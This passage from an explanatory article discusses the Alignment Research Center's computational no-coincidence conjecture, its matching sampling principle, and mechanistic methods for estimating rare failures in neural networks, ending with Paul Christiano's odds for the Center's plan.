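A rejection is also inconclusive, because different advice might have worked. It follows that the circuit isn't zero-avoiding only if V rejects every possible π, and there are exponentially many of them. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the right π in a reasonable time, or that a human could understand it. The advice might not even describe a structure in any natural sense, although the Center hopes it does.

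### Is the conjecture true?

The conjecture still seems to be open in early December 2026. The evidence for it is thin. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Center reports that small zero-avoiding circuits in its experiments had a very obvious structure, but large ones might not. A version it had studied earlier, about graphs with surprisingly many triangles, turned out to be true, but for reasons that don't seem to carry over to circuits. A member of the Center also says in the comments that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

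One commenter objects that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking every case. Hilton agrees that unsurprising facts need no explanation. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The conjecture, however, concerns a property so unlikely that luck shouldn't produce even one example. Hilton explains why the two cases differ but still assumes that chance and structure are the only possibilities.

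The conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true. The Center suspects that it does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit is zero-avoiding by pure luck. Researchers could still find a particular V that appears to work.

Others have tried to strengthen the conjecture or adapt it to neural networks. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that the conjecture, together with a further assumption, implies a stronger version. A similar conjecture for neural networks needs random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly unrelated. Very wide networks have this property if their nonlinear function averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The function max(0, s) averages about 0.4, so that amount must first be subtracted from it.

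### Estimating how often something fails

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to a more practical goal, estimating a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling can. This matters most for rare events. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a disaster that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the disaster in a random sample would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

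The same approach could in principle apply to a proposed circuit. A program could run the circuit and the model on the same input and return 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. Its average output is the rate of disagreement, and a good estimate of that average could reveal a rate far too small for sampling to detect.

In its matching sampling principle, the Center hopes that every type of network has an estimation method that takes the weights and an explanation not much longer than the weights. Given as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, the method should be at least as accurate as averaging 1/ε² random runs. The method has to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer, and the accuracy requirement applies on average over these questions.

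The method must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not defined formally. Roughly, it means the method may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, until someone supplies a reason why the other outputs should also be 1.

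The Alignment Research Center has made the most progress on networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that are significantly better than those from random sampling for wide networks. The method passes a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any particular input. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, s) and s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is about 0.4. The full method also tracks how the activations vary together.

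Random networks have no learned behaviour for a circuit to explain, so the harder test is whether the approach works on trained ones. As of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

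These estimates would not be certificates. According to the 2025 post, the method need not be able to verify its explanation, because the explanation would come from a separate program that monitored the network's training. Someone given only the finished network and a stranger's explanation would have no such assurance.

A checker may also need to watch the network train. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, a checker who saw only the finished weights could not recover the structure needed for a proof or estimate. The Center therefore plans to record structure as it appears during training.

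Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that good explanations of neural networks exist, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
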